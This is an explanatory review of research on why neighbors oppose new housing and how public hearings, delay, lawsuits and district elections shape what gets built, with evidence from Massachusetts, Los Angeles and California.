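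The zoning result is less certain than the main one. Only 1.2% of voters had a zoning question on their ballot in the three elections with data on local questions, and those places may differ from others. Some of the other categories don't fit the pattern. The effect of owning on turnout was smaller when the ballot included taxes for a town's running costs, even though those taxes matter to owners. Buying a home also tends to coincide with marriage, children or a new job. The effect was larger for younger buyers and for buyers of single-family houses, which suggests that family life explains part of it, but the effect was still substantial among people who were over 40 at the start of the study.

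Two other findings fit the asset explanation less well. Hall and Yoder found no substantial difference between buyers with and without a mortgage, even though those with one should be more anxious about prices because a small fall can wipe out much of their investment. Buying a home also raised turnout in national general elections by 4 to 8 points, although Congress and the president don't decide what gets built next door. Hall and Yoder suggest that voting in local elections becomes a habit and that federal housing policy also gives owners a reason to care about national politics.

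The participation condition doesn't explain these results well. If a zoning measure could lower a house's value by $5,000 and one vote has a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding it, the expected benefit of voting is 50 cents, which is too little to explain why owners turn out for zoning. More likely, owning a home makes people follow zoning and feel that they ought to have a say, and some of them then vote or attend hearings without calculating the odds.

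Turnout records also don't show which side people took. Hall told Simmons (2022), who reported on the study for Stanford's business school, that the paper has no direct evidence that homeowners used their votes to resist new housing, although he thinks this is likely. Researchers have mostly relied on surveys to learn people's views on housing, but the people surveyed may never attend a hearing.

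### Renters who object

In the online Massachusetts hearings, support for projects was low among renters too, which suggests that fear for house values doesn't explain all the opposition. *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (Hankinson 2018) offers a reason that doesn't depend on owning a home.

He showed about 3,000 people across the country pairs of imaginary buildings and asked which they preferred. The buildings varied at random in seven ways, including height, distance from the respondent's home and the share of units for low-income residents. Moving a building from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away reduced homeowners' support by about 10 percentage points. Renters on average showed no such drop, and they liked buildings with affordable units slightly more when the buildings were close.

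The exception was the fifth of cities with the highest rents, where the average rent was above $2,247 a month. There, renters' support for a nearby building fell by 12 points if all its units were at market rate, though these renters still favored more housing in the city as a whole. Hankinson argues that they worry a new market-rate building will draw richer people to the street and encourage landlords to raise rents or evict. As evidence, he found the drop among renters who wanted the city's housing prices to fall, but not among those content with stable or rising prices. He acknowledges that there is limited evidence that new buildings raise rents nearby.

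Hankinson found a starker result in his exit poll of 1,660 San Francisco voters in November 2015, when the ballot included Proposition I, which would have halted most market-rate building in the Mission District for at least 18 months. He asked whether they would support a similar ban in their own neighborhood, and 62% of renters said yes, compared with 40% of homeowners. Yet 84% of the renters also said they would vote to increase the city's housing by 10%. About half of those renters still supported the ban in their own neighborhood.

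These results are consistent with the idea that people protect their material interests, since the renters' motive is still money. But they show that someone can have a large stake in a building without owning an asset. In the worked example every renter saves $30, but a renter across the street who expects a $200 rent increase would have as much reason to attend as an owner. If renters fear displacement, adding affordable units should also reduce opposition among those nearby in expensive cities, a prediction that doesn't follow from the homevoter hypothesis. Homeowners in Hankinson's survey showed the opposite pattern, with proximity lowering their support by 12 points for a building with affordable units and 8 points for a market-rate one.

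### Liberal homeowners

Many residents of expensive cities say government should help the poor, including by housing them. Marble and Nall (2021) asked in *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology* whether such beliefs make homeowners more willing to accept apartments. They surveyed 4,100 people in the 20 largest metropolitan areas and classed respondents as liberal if they agreed that the federal government should ensure housing for all Americans.

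On a scale from 1 to 5, liberal owners rated a proposed 120-unit apartment building in their community 2.89 on average, conservative owners 2.61, and liberal renters 3.68. The gap between liberal renters and liberal owners was nearly three times the gap between liberal and conservative owners. Liberal owners were much more supportive than conservative owners of policies such as rent control and housing vouchers, which spread their costs widely and don't put a building next to anyone's house.

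In a separate experiment, Marble and Nall told some respondents that economists had shown that building more housing in an area can reduce prices, an argument housing advocates use to win support. The message reduced support for apartment buildings among liberal owners by 0.28 points, to about the level among conservative owners. When the message added that lower prices help low- and middle-income families, liberal owners' support only returned to its level without any message.

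The price experiment is good evidence that owners respond to a threat to their property. But other results in the same survey are hard to explain by property values alone. Liberal owners did not object significantly more to the 120-unit building when it was a quarter of a mile away, or when housing-voucher recipients would fill half of it. And owners supported new single-family houses on large lots about as strongly as renters did, even after reading that more housing lowers prices. New houses add to the supply just as apartments do, so owners who only wanted to prevent a fall in prices should have objected to both.

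Manville (2021), in *Liberals and Housing*, questions whether liberal homeowners who oppose new housing are betraying their principles. Owning a home can pull liberals away from their ideals only if they think market-rate development serves those ideals. A liberal who sees it as a gift to developers can oppose it sincerely, whether they own or rent.

### Appearance and symbols

The owners' preference for houses over apartments suggests that the kind of building matters as well as the supply of housing. *How sociotropic aesthetic judgments drive opposition to dense housing development* (Broockman, Elmendorf and Kalla, 2026) argues that many people oppose dense buildings because they think such buildings look wrong in low-rise surroundings. "Sociotropic" means that people judge what is good for the community rather than for themselves.

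Two of their findings are hard to explain by property values or dislike of building nearby. Homeowners in neighborhoods that are already dense largely support more dense building there. And people in dense neighborhoods are more willing to have it on their own block than in a low-density neighborhood elsewhere. Most voters think dense buildings don't fit in less dense areas, even areas where they don't live. An owner concerned only with their home's value would have no reason to care how a suburb across town looks.

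*Political Architecture* (2025) used realistic images of buildings and neighborhoods in survey experiments and found that people were more likely to support a building that matched its surroundings in height and style. Owners' decisions in Houston also provide some evidence that taste matters. When the city reduced its minimum lot size to permit denser houses, it let owners on individual blocks opt out, and *Not in My Back Yard* (Dobbels and Tavakalov, 2024) found that tastes for neighborhood characteristics played an important part in the politics of the change. Taste and money can overlap, since an owner who likes low houses may also expect buyers to pay more for a street that has them.

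Opponents who talk about appearance or neighborhood character may have both genuine aesthetic concerns and other motives. Marble and Nall point out that speakers seldom cite their own finances in public and prefer to mention traffic, schools or children's safety. Broockman and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people's aesthetic concerns are genuine and affect their support for building.

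In *The Symbolic Politics of Housing*, Broockman, Elmendorf and Kalla argue more broadly that people acquire warm or hostile feelings toward certain groups and symbols, often early in life, and later judge policies by the symbols that come to mind. Someone who dislikes developers might oppose a law that seems to reward them, without considering its effect on local rents. *The Symbolic Politics of Housing* points out that homeownership often fails to predict views on housing policy, and that much recent policy sets general rules, so there is no particular building for anyone to live near. Unlike the explanations based on money, this account predicts that describing a policy so that it brings a different group to mind will change people's opinions even when their own gains and losses stay the same.

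Feelings about symbols probably explain votes on statewide laws better than they explain attendance at hearings, since nearly everyone has feelings about developers but very few people attend. To explain why people from a particular street turn up, researchers still need to identify something about that street, such as a threat to its property values, rents or appearance.

### Beliefs about supply and price

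The worked example assumed that renters know the building would save them $30. *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024) reports three surveys of urban and suburban voters. Many wanted lower housing prices, but only 30 to 40% believed that a larger supply would bring them. The same people understood supply and demand well enough in other markets, but they blamed landlords and developers for housing prices. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) presents this disbelief as an alternative to explanations based on owners' self-interest.

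A renter who doesn't believe that new buildings lower rents sees no benefit in speaking for one, and a renter who blames developers for high rents may see a reason to speak against one. These beliefs also lead people to favor other remedies. *Housing supply skepticism* (2025), a research summary from the American Economic Association, lists price controls, limits on development and requirements to include below-market homes.

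These beliefs are hard to reconcile with one version of the homevoter hypothesis, because owners who don't think more housing lowers prices can't be opposing it for that reason. They can still fear that a particular building will bring noise, shade or traffic and make their own house harder to sell, which is closer to what Fischel had in mind. Their beliefs may also explain why the economists' message made Marble and Nall's liberal owners less supportive, since some of them may not have thought of new housing as a threat to prices until they read it.

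If mistaken beliefs were the main obstacle, explaining the economics to renters should turn more of them into supporters. Marble and Nall tested this with the same message, and renters' support for apartments did not measurably rise. But one sentence in a survey teaches people little. In a separate online sample, it raised the share of people who agreed that more supply would reduce prices, but only by six percentage points.

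## How does a right to speak become a power to block?

A planning board can listen to twenty opponents and still approve a building. But a developer can also end up with a smaller building, or none, after a series of hearings, even though the board never voted no. Einstein and colleagues traced how this happened to one proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one in Worcester.

### Two projects in Massachusetts

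In 2016 a developer asked the Cambridge Planning Board for permission to turn an abandoned commercial warehouse into four homes. All the neighbors who came opposed the plan, objecting to its density, the shortage of parking and the demolition work. More than one mentioned houses sinking. A board member said that, given what the neighbors had told them, it would be very hard to make the findings needed for approval that night. This member suggested that the developer talk to the neighbors and that the board ask for a parking or traffic analysis. Another member wanted a geotechnical study of how the ground would behave under the building.

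The developer returned three months later with a parking study and a geotechnical study, each of which would have cost thousands of dollars. The plan now had three homes instead of four, because several neighbors thought four was too many. It also had two parking spaces per home instead of one, which raised the total from four spaces to six.

Worcester is a poorer, formerly industrial city 40 miles from Boston. In 2015 its zoning board considered a proposal for 36 condominiums. One opponent, a former board member speaking for a neighborhood group, argued that the project didn't fit the neighborhood and didn't meet the legal test of hardship that an owner must pass to get a variance. The chair thought the design looked like an institution and worried about the project's density and the amount of paved ground. He asked the developer to meet the neighbors again, and the board postponed the rest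 of the hearing for six weeks.

The developer came back with 24 units. A neighbor reported that the meeting had produced no compromise and that residents did not want this type of project at all. One board member said the developer had dealt with some of his concerns, but that the building still didn't quite fit in and would add traffic. Another member agreed, and the developer withdrew the proposal.

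Einstein and colleagues chose these cities partly because they expected officials there to welcome housing. Cambridge is very liberal and badly short of homes, and poorer cities like Worcester usually want the tax revenue. That makes the outcomes more striking, but two projects can't show how often hearings end this way. How much of the result the neighbors caused is also uncertain. The Worcester chair had his own complaints about the design, and if the hardship objection was correct, the board had a legal reason to refuse the variance even without the neighbors.

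### How delay becomes refusal

Both boards responded to the objections by postponing a decision and asking for changes. A planning board member in a Massachusetts suburb told Einstein and colleagues that she typically wouldn't refuse a project because of public opposition but "would slow it down a lot". A housing consultant said opposition usually led to money for the neighbors, delays or changes to the project, all of which raise its cost.

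Delay is expensive because developers have usually borrowed money, or tied up their investors' money, to secure the land. Developers call the interest, property tax and insurance they pay while a site sits idle carrying costs. In an invented example, if the land for a four-home project like the one in Cambridge cost $1.2 million and the developer paid 10% a year to finance it, three months of delay would cost $30,000. Two studies might add $10,000. Spread over three homes, the total is about $13,000 each.

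Losing the fourth home matters much more. Three buyers instead of four now have to cover the price of the land, which raises the land cost per home from $300,000 to $400,000. The developer may respond by building larger and more expensive homes, as Einstein and colleagues think probably happened in Cambridge. If buyers won't pay that much, the developer is better off selling the site.

A housing lawyer told Einstein and colleagues that "the ability of anyone to delay development is the ability to kill it". This is too strong as a general rule, since the Cambridge developer carried on after a three-month delay. In Worcester the wait between hearings was only six weeks. The developer there probably gave up mainly because the project had lost a third of its homes and the board still wasn't satisfied, rather than because of what the delay had already cost. Another round would have cost more money,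 with no assurance of a permit.

Construction unions have this leverage too. They speak at hearings, often to press for union labor on a project. Hankinson, Magazinnik and Weissman (2024), in *Local Interest Group Participation in the Housing Entitlement Process*, searched meeting transcripts from 590 cities and towns and found unions doing this in 59. For 164 cities, they also had an estimate of the "zoning tax", the extra value land gains when its owner wins permission to build. Unions were 11 percentage points more likely to have appeared where this value was one standard deviation higher, which makes sense if they go where developers can afford concessions.

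A carpenters' union representative told officials that the union would oppose a project until the developer committed to a contractor who met local labor standards. Hankinson and colleagues warn that several groups demanding shares of the same profit can "overfish", leaving so little that the developer withdraws and no one gets anything. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

### Why officials give way

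Officials often know less about a street than its residents do. The Cambridge board member who wanted a geotechnical study was reacting to specific reports of sinking houses, and a careful official might well do the same. According to Einstein and colleagues, officials also often hear support for a project only from its developer, who has too much money at stake to be convincing about its public benefits. The Milwaukee alderman they interviewed said that abutters' voices "carry a lot of weight" in how he votes and that sometimes a single voice is enough.

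Many mayors also think that a few people have a large influence. Einstein and colleagues surveyed 115 mayors of American cities with more than 75,000 people and asked whether majority public opinion or a "small group with strong views" had more influence on housing development. Sixty percent chose the small group. Every mayor who described such a group described opponents of housing, including older residents and well-organized neighborhood associations. However, only a quarter of the mayors they approached took part, and the question offered just two answers. A mayor who has lost a fight over a building may also blame a vocal minority.

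Elections could explain why officials listen to such a group. Most voters will never learn how a councilor voted on one apartment building, but the people who spoke against it might remember. They threaten the councilor's reelection only if they know what the councilor did and are willing to vote accordingly. In *Public Commenting and Accountability*, a 2025 conference abstract, Sahn and Simko proposed to test this by going back to people who had commented at public meetings. They planned to measure how often commenters openly threatened to withdraw their support, whether they later remembered their own position and the decision, and whether those who had lost thought worse of the incumbents and were less likely to vote for them. The abstract gives no results, so it is still a plausible hypothesis that officials fear losing commenters' votes.

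There is better evidence that it matters who votes in local elections. Ornstein (2019), in *Election Timing and the Politics of Urban Growth*, found that homeowners make up a significantly higher share of voters in "off-cycle" city elections (those held on different dates from national ones) than in presidential elections. In California, ballot measures to permit new housing are more likely to fail off-cycle, and cities with off-cycle elections issue fewer residential building permits. Those cities may also differ from others in other ways. The pattern also concerns homeowners in general, most of whom never attend a hearing, so it doesn't show that councilors fear the speakers in particular.

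Many members of planning and zoning boards are appointed, so elections put less direct pressure on them. They may still want to avoid embarrassing the officials who appointed them and to keep the town out of court. They may also share the neighbors' views.

### The threat of a lawsuit

Some of the speakers in the Massachusetts minutes brought lawyers with them. In a few cases, Einstein and colleagues found the same people among the plaintiffs in later suits against the project. A suit can hurt a developer even if it fails, because legal fees and carrying costs mount and a building permit can expire while the case goes on. In Brookline, next to Boston, 75 residents sued over the redevelopment of a Catholic church after hiring a specialist in church law to challenge the archdiocese's right to sell it. The parties settled, but the case delayed the project by a year.

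Cuttner, Hübert and Montagnes (2024), in *The Public Meeting Paradox*, who recount the Brookline case, argue that lawsuits are the main obstacle and that hearings full of opponents can actually lead to larger buildings. In their mathematical model, a developer proposes a project of size x and each neighbor then decides whether to sue. A neighbor's satisfaction with the project is

bx − cx²

where b is the benefit of new housing to the community and c is the harm to that neighbor. Because the harm grows with the square of the size, each additional floor bothers the neighbor more than the one before. The size that the neighbor likes best is b/2c. Some neighbors are strong opponents, with a high c, and others are weak opponents, with a low c, but the developer doesn't know which kind live near the site.

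Suing costs both sides money. If any neighbor wins, the court cuts the project back to a size that is clearly legal. When k neighbors sue separately and each has a probability p of winning, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With three suits that each have a 20% chance of success, the developer has a 49% chance of losing at least one.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a meeting might help. A 12-unit building would earn the developer $1.2 million, but a strong opponent would sue and turn that profit into a $600,000 loss. An 8-unit building would earn $600,000, and nobody would sue. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a strong opponent lives nearby, the larger building would earn only $480,000 on average, so the developer proposes eight units. A meeting beforehand lets the developer propose eight units when a strong opponent appears and twelve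 when none does. Projects then average 10.4 units instead of eight. Supporters at the meeting would only make it harder to tell whether anyone there was likely to sue, so the developer in the model prefers an audience of opponents.

Cuttner and colleagues point out that the officials in their model can't reject a project. Officials in Cambridge and Worcester could, and developers there cut their projects after board members showed reluctance to approve them. The model also leaves out coordination among neighbors, though a real meeting allows opponents to find one another and share the cost of a lawyer. The model therefore doesn't show that hearings have increased housing anywhere. But it gives a reason to doubt that abolishing a hearing would help much if neighbors could still sue, because developers might propose small buildings to be safe.

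Under the model, the low number of appeals in San Francisco could mean that the threat of an appeal is so effective that opponents rarely need to carry it out, or that it is too weak to matter.

### How much slower is discretionary review?

Researchers can measure delay more easily than fear of a lawsuit. The best comparison comes from Los Angeles, where a program for housing near transit began in 2017. The Transit Oriented Communities program let many large projects have by-right approval that would previously have needed discretionary review, and it simplified the review for many others. Manville, Gray and Phillips (2022), in *By Transit, By-Right*, used the program to compare approval times. The medians were:

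| | By-right approval | Discretionary review |
|---|---|---|
| In the program | 434 days | 487 days |
| Outside the program | 492 days | 731 days |

Discretionary projects took about eight months longer than by-right ones outside the program, but less than two months longer inside it. Some of the delay therefore seems to come from how a city runs its reviews rather than from discretion itself. By-right projects took more than a year even though no board had to vote on them. Technical checks, slow staff and developers' own revisions can all cause delays, and these would remain even if the city abolished every hearing.

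The published version of the study, *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (2023), covers roughly 350 apartment projects that received permits between January 2018 and March 2020. By-right approval was an estimated 28% faster, after accounting for differences among the projects and their neighborhoods. By-right approval times also varied less, which matters to a developer who has to tell a lender when construction will start.

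The researchers acknowledge some selection bias. Developers had some choice of approval route, and those with straightforward plans may have been more likely to choose by-right approval. The study also covers only projects that obtained permits, so it would exclude a project like the one in Worcester, which the developer withdrew. Comparing waiting times therefore misses the most serious harm discretionary review could do, which is to stop a project entirely.

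Faster approval should produce more housing. Stuart Gabriel and Edward Kung studied every apartment project that received a permit in the city of Los Angeles between 2010 and 2022. According to their abstract, quoted in *Approval timelines really matter for housing* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cutting the length and uncertainty of approvals by 25% would raise the rate of housing production by at least 11.9%. That figure counts only the earlier completion of projects that developers had already started, and the estimate rises to 33.0% when it includes new projects that faster approval would encourage.

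Many projects already have by-right approval and wouldn't speed up, so these results together don't imply that by-right approval would add between 12 and 33% to the city's new housing. The transit program's record is also discouraging. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Stephanie Kestelman, which found that the city's recent permitting reforms had little apparent effect on construction. Shorter waits may not be enough to get more homes built if other obstacles, such as construction costs, remain.

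*Delay Tactics*, a description of research in progress at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports an early finding from Los Angeles that projects with longer approval processes are less likely to be completed. The delay may have stopped some of them, but difficult projects could also take longer to approve and be more likely to fail for other reasons.

### What developers pay to avoid the process

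Soltas and Gruber measured the burden of permitting by what developers pay to avoid it. In Los Angeles County, some landowners take a complete set of building plans through every approval and then sell the land with the permits ready to issue, so the buyer can start construction immediately. The price difference between this land and similar land without permits shows how much developers will pay to skip the process.

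Soltas and Gruber looked at properties that owners had listed for sale more than once between 1995 and 2024. They compared the change in a lot's price when it gained permits with the change over the same period for lots that still had none. Directly comparing land with and without permits would be misleading, because owners may seek permits for their best sites. On vacant land, permits raised the price by 50%, or about $48 per square foot. The typical premium was around $770,000 per property.

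Buyers of such land were also 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years, over a baseline of 35%. This result is less certain than the price premium because it comes from comparing different sites, rather than the same site before and after approval. Soltas and Gruber estimate that avoiding the wait accounts for between half and nearly all of the premium, and that avoiding the work and expense of getting approval accounts for the rest.

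Soltas and Gruber then asked how far permitting could explain Los Angeles's high home prices. In 2024 the median home sold for about 120% more than it would have cost to build. Economists often treat this gap as a measure of how much regulation holds back supply. If land is worth $100 without permits and $150 with them, permission accounts for $50, or one third of the value. In their model the same fraction applies to the gap between home prices and construction costs, so permitting explains about a third of that gap. They do not estimate how many homes the city has lost.

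Their method separates permitting from some other causes of high building costs. It compares the same lot over time, so fixed differences in location or zoning can't explain the premium. The size of the proposed buildings didn't explain it either, which suggests that developers weren't simply paying for permission to build something larger than the neighborhood usually allows. Sellers had already paid permit fees equal to only about 1.2% of the value of the raw land. The buyer pays the larger fees due when the city issues the permit, so those shouldn't affect the premium.

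However, the method doesn't separate the effect of hearings from the effect of slow staff. Soltas and Gruber use "permitting" to cover both the planning stage, which involves discretion and sometimes public hearings, and the later technical check of the plans. In the city of Los Angeles, a project needs planning review if it has at least 50 homes or asks for a variance. Most of the approved plans for new homes on vacant land were for single-family houses, and many of those would have needed only the technical check.

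If hearings accounted for most of the premium, it should be noticeably larger for apartment buildings, which are more likely to face planning review. Soltas and Gruber found little evidence of this on vacant land, but on sites that already had a building, the premium was largest for apartments. Some of the premium may have nothing to do with the approval process. For example, a seller who has obtained permits has probably found out whether the soil is contaminated, and Soltas and Gruber calculate that resolving such risks could explain up to 40% of the premium.

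### When council members represent one district

Changes to local elections help separate the effect of politics from that of paperwork. In an at-large system, every voter in a city helps choose every council member. In a district or ward system, each member represents one part of the city. Switching from at-large to district elections leaves the right to speak at a hearing unchanged, but it makes a neighborhood's objections matter more to at least one of the officials who hear them. The other members often defer to that colleague on projects in the district because they expect the same courtesy in their own, so the neighborhood often needs to persuade only one member.

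Hankinson and Magazinnik (2023), in *The Supply-Equity Trade-Off*, studied 60 California cities that switched to district elections, or committed to do so, under pressure from a state voting rights law. The law was meant to help racial minorities win seats, and housing played no visible part in the decisions to switch. The timing depended partly on when activists and lawyers sued each city, so the researchers could compare cities that had already switched with similar ones that had not yet.

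After switching to district elections, cities issued permits for 55% fewer homes in multifamily buildings each year. This estimate is very large but uncertain. Its p-value is .08, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would occur about 8% of the time if districts had no effect. Based on the published standard error, the plausible range is from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 10%. The evidence is stronger for some kinds of city. Permits fell by 71% in highly segregated cities, by 73% where one racial group had held far more than its share of council seats, and by 74% where the group that dominated the council was a relatively small part of the population. The estimated effect on single-family houses was much smaller and too uncertain to interpret.

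Hankinson and Magazinnik also found that when six cities used at-large elections, neighborhoods with many minority residents received 36% more approved homes than white neighborhoods. This gap disappeared after the cities switched to district elections. White neighborhoods had apparently been able to keep housing out under at-large elections, and district elections gave other neighborhoods the same power.

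*Warding Off Development* (Mast 2022) used a much larger national sample of about 2,500 towns between 1980 and 2018, including 238 that moved from at-large to ward elections. In the towns that switched, the number of homes permitted fell by about 20% relative to towns that kept at-large elections. The two groups had followed very similar trends before the change. Courts or states required some towns to switch, but others chose to, so other differences between towns are more likely to have affected this result than the California one. But the larger sample makes the estimate more precise, and 20% is probably a better guide to the typical effect than 55%.

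The studies disagree about which homes are affected. Mast found similar falls for single-family and multifamily housing, but the California effect was concentrated in multifamily buildings. An earlier version of Mast's paper (2020) estimated falls of 47% for multifamily homes and 12% for single-family ones, so his breakdown by type seems less reliable than his overall result.

The disagreement matters because single-family houses can often be built by right. If permits for them fall as much as permits for apartments, then neighbors' objections to individual projects can't fully explain the drop. Ward councils may also pass stricter zoning, and Mast says he can't tell how much of the drop comes from blocked projects and how much from tighter rules. The two can reinforce each other, since stricter zoning forces more developers to ask the council for special approval.

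### Why nobody has isolated the effect of hearings

These studies give good reason to think that slow approval and neighborhood control reduce housing supply, but none measures what would happen if a city stopped letting people speak and changed nothing else. Einstein and colleagues explain that the ideal study would randomly assign public hearings to some towns, or at least compare towns with and without them. This isn't possible in Massachusetts because state law requires hearings everywhere, and similar rules are common across the country.

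Following projects through the approval process doesn't solve the problem, because developers adjust their proposals to the opposition they expect. Suppose a developer who could profitably build twelve apartments proposes eight because the last person to propose twelve spent a difficult year seeking approval. The neighbors don't object, and the board approves all eight. A researcher who compares the proposal with the final building will conclude that the hearing had no effect, even though the developer left out four apartments to avoid a fight there. If the developer decides not to buy the site, there is no proposal to study.

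Hearings can also look more harmful than they are when developers anticipate them. A developer who expects to bargain may ask for 36 units in the hope of getting 24. If the board then cuts the project to 24, the neighbors appear to have eliminated 12 homes that the developer never expected to build. The Worcester minutes contain no evidence that this happened there, but they probably wouldn't even if it had.

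The effect of a hearing also depends on the zoning. Einstein and colleagues note that the most heavily regulated places in Massachusetts permit the least multifamily housing, but those places have both stricter rules and more projects that need a hearing, so the pattern doesn't separate the effects of the two. In Worcester, the developer went before the board because the zoning did not allow the project by right. If the city had only abolished the hearing, the 36 condominiums would have been illegal, whereas zoning that allowed them by right would have let the developer build without approval from the neighbors or the board.

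## When is neighbors' influence legitimate, and when is it capture?

The neighbors who opposed the condominiums in Worcester were using a right that state law gave them, and officials are supposed to consider what they hear. So showing that neighbors influence decisions doesn't show that their influence is illegitimate. Critics of project hearings make a stronger charge, which is capture. They mean that a group has gained control of a procedure meant for everyone affected, and that its interests differ from those of the whole. The term comes from the study of regulators, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to police.

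To make the charge stick, a critic has to show four things:

1. The people who speak are unlike the people the decision affects.
2. The speakers' interests differ from those people's interests.
3. Officials do what the speakers want.
4. The people affected end up worse off.

All four have to hold. If officials ignore a crowd of unrepresentative speakers, for example, the crowd has captured nothing.

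### Are the speakers unrepresentative?

People who speak at public meetings are unrepresentative by age and race, both around Boston and in California. But so are the people who take part in most kinds of politics, so these gaps matter only if they are larger than the ones people accept elsewhere. In California, the gap in homeownership isn't larger. Homeowners are 74% of the speakers at council meetings, and Martin and Venugopal cite an estimate that they are about 73% of the state's likely voters.

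White people are so overrepresented among speakers at public meetings that Martin and Venugopal think the speakers resemble campaign donors more than the electorate. Few people would accept donors as representative of the public. The white share of Democratic donors is 19 points higher than the white share of non-donors.

A deeper objection is that speakers don't need to be representative. In *The use of direct democracy to decide housing site allocations*, Bradley (2019) argues that people take part in planning because an issue touches their own lives, which is how democratic debate normally starts. In his view, planners who dismiss objectors as selfish want to hear from people with no stake in the matter, who wouldn't take part. This is a good reason to let self-interested people speak, but a weaker reason to do what they ask when other people with an interest in the decision are absent.

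### Whose interests does the decision affect?

Neighbors can reply that they *are* the people affected, since they, unlike residents across town, will live with the noise, shade and traffic. To judge this reply, we need a way to decide who counts as affected.

In political philosophy, the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their own lives.

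The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because nobody can be sure whom a decision will affect until officials have made it, and what they decide depends partly on who took part. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts the implication that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He thinks including people with no stake does no harm, because they would vote more or less at random.

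Goodin also applies the principle to people who don't exist yet. They can't vote, but he points out that the principle concerns affected interests, which others can represent, as parents do for young children. Such representation works poorly for people living 300 years from now, whom nobody knows or feels close to. For them he favors legal duties that bind today's majority, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when the government breaks them.

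The future residents of an apartment building are an easier case. Most of them are already alive, even if nobody can identify them yet. On Goodin's reading, they don't need to be identified, because everyone who might live there has a claim now, including people in other towns. Existing institutions have little room for this claim. Fung and Gray describe outsiders whose interests a democracy profoundly affects but who have no democratic way to influence it, because it is organized by territory. A household that can't afford to live in a town is in that position.

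*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of setting the boundaries of a democracy. Under that reading, the whole world would get a vote on four homes in Cambridge, which doesn't help the planning board decide whom to invite. The paper also notes that if a right to take part rests on interests, it isn't obvious that everyone's right should be equal. Some supporters of the principle would give people influence in proportion to their stakes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues that this approach fits best with the view that democracy is a method of adding up interests.

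If say were weighted by stakes, the neighbors' share would depend on how many other people have a stake. In the invented example of the 100-unit building, each neighbor stood to lose $5,000 and each renter to gain $30, so one neighbor would get as much say as 167 renters. But the 40 neighbors together would have only 18% of the say, because they account for $200,000 of the $1.1 million at stake. At the hearing, they supplied all the testimony except the developer's.

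Nobody can measure the stakes in a real project this neatly. The principle therefore gives future residents a good claim to be heard, or to have someone speak for them, but a board can't use it to decide how much weight to give them. The principle also supports the neighbors' claim to be heard.

### Do officials do what the speakers want?

The voting records of California's city councils suggest that speakers rarely defeat proposals. Martin and Venugopal found that only about 1% of council votes fail and that 87% are unanimous. Close votes are more common on land use than on any other subject, but they occur on only about 4% of land use items.

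These figures cover everything a council does, and they miss what happens before a vote, so they can't settle the matter. A developer who expects to lose can withdraw or shrink the project before the vote, as the developers in Worcester and Cambridge did. Cambridge has written this kind of bargaining into its law. *Overparticipation* (Lemar 2021) reports that the city's zoning ordinance requires applicants for certain permits to consult affected neighbors first and to explain how the proposal responds to what they said. The planning board must then consider whether the applicant made reasonable efforts to address the neighbors' concerns. A board that presses a developer to satisfy the neighbors may therefore be following the ordinance.

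Lemar also describes a case in which officials openly took the neighbors' side. She was a lawyer for a small housing authority that wanted to replace 50 outdated apartments for elderly people with homes for 67 low-income families, in a well-off and disproportionately white waterfront suburb. State law limited the grounds on which the town could refuse. The planning commission kept the hearing open for almost five months and then rejected the proposal, citing the public testimony and using legal arguments the neighbors had devised. This is only one case, and Lemar represented the losing side, but it is hard to see how the officials could have reached their decision independently.

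Developers may also give way to the neighbors without any push from officials. In the model by Cuttner and colleagues, they do so because they fear a lawsuit. If that is the usual reason, the neighbors' power comes from the courts rather than from control over officials.

### Are the people affected worse off?

There is fairly good evidence that neighborhood control reduces the housing supply, though nobody has isolated the effect of hearings. But a smaller supply doesn't necessarily leave the people affected worse off on balance. Defenders argue that hearings prevent other harms, especially to poor tenants.

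In expensive cities, tenants' groups and their lawyers use hearings to bargain with developers. Lemar summarizes law professor Scott Cummings's account of a Los Angeles dispute in which a coalition that included labor groups could credibly threaten to disrupt a developer's approvals. The developer signed a community benefits agreement, a contract that promises benefits to local residents in return for their support. By-right approval removes this bargaining power. After Miami adopted a code in 2009 that let conforming projects go ahead without discretionary review, three lawyers who worked with residents there complained that the community had lost its leverage. Miami had by then held hundreds of public meetings about the code over more than five years, but tenants can't use a meeting about general rules to bargain with a particular developer.

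Lemar is sympathetic to these groups, since she teaches students to represent them, but she thinks they are wrong to rely on delay. Delay works for anyone who is organized and has a lawyer, and homeowners in her waterfront suburb used the same methods, and much of the same language about community, to keep poor families out. She also doubts that private development drives displacement in most American cities, though New York, San Francisco and Washington may be exceptions. The tenants' case is therefore strongest in a few very expensive cities and for buildings that would replace occupied homes, and it doesn't help justify a hearing on an abandoned warehouse.

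The other part of the defense is historical. Before residents had these rights, governments and developers did much as they liked, which led to urban renewal. New Haven cleared nearly 900 homes for a highway link, and most of the land was still vacant decades later. Even McNee and Pojani, who blame neighborhood opposition for part of San Francisco's housing shortage, warn against assuming that planners know best. They point out that planning decisions have been known to systematically favor developers where the public can't scrutinize them.

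This is a serious objection to abolishing hearings. However, the worst abuses came from governments with federal money to clear whole districts, and Lemar notes that the money shrank in the 1960s and 1970s. A family adding an apartment to its house doesn't pose the same danger, yet in many towns it faces the same kind of hearing.

### What a hearing is for

A hearing may serve to tell officials things they don't know, a more modest purpose than the one assumed so far, which was to find out what the public wants. Cuttner and colleagues cite a study of Santa Ana, California, which found that residents used council and school board meetings to inform officials rather than to influence decisions directly.

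If this is the purpose, it matters much less who the speakers are. Someone who has watched the street flood every spring is worth listening to, whatever their age or race, and the people who know about the flooding are mostly those who live there. A random sample of Cambridge residents probably couldn't have told the planning board about the sinking houses.

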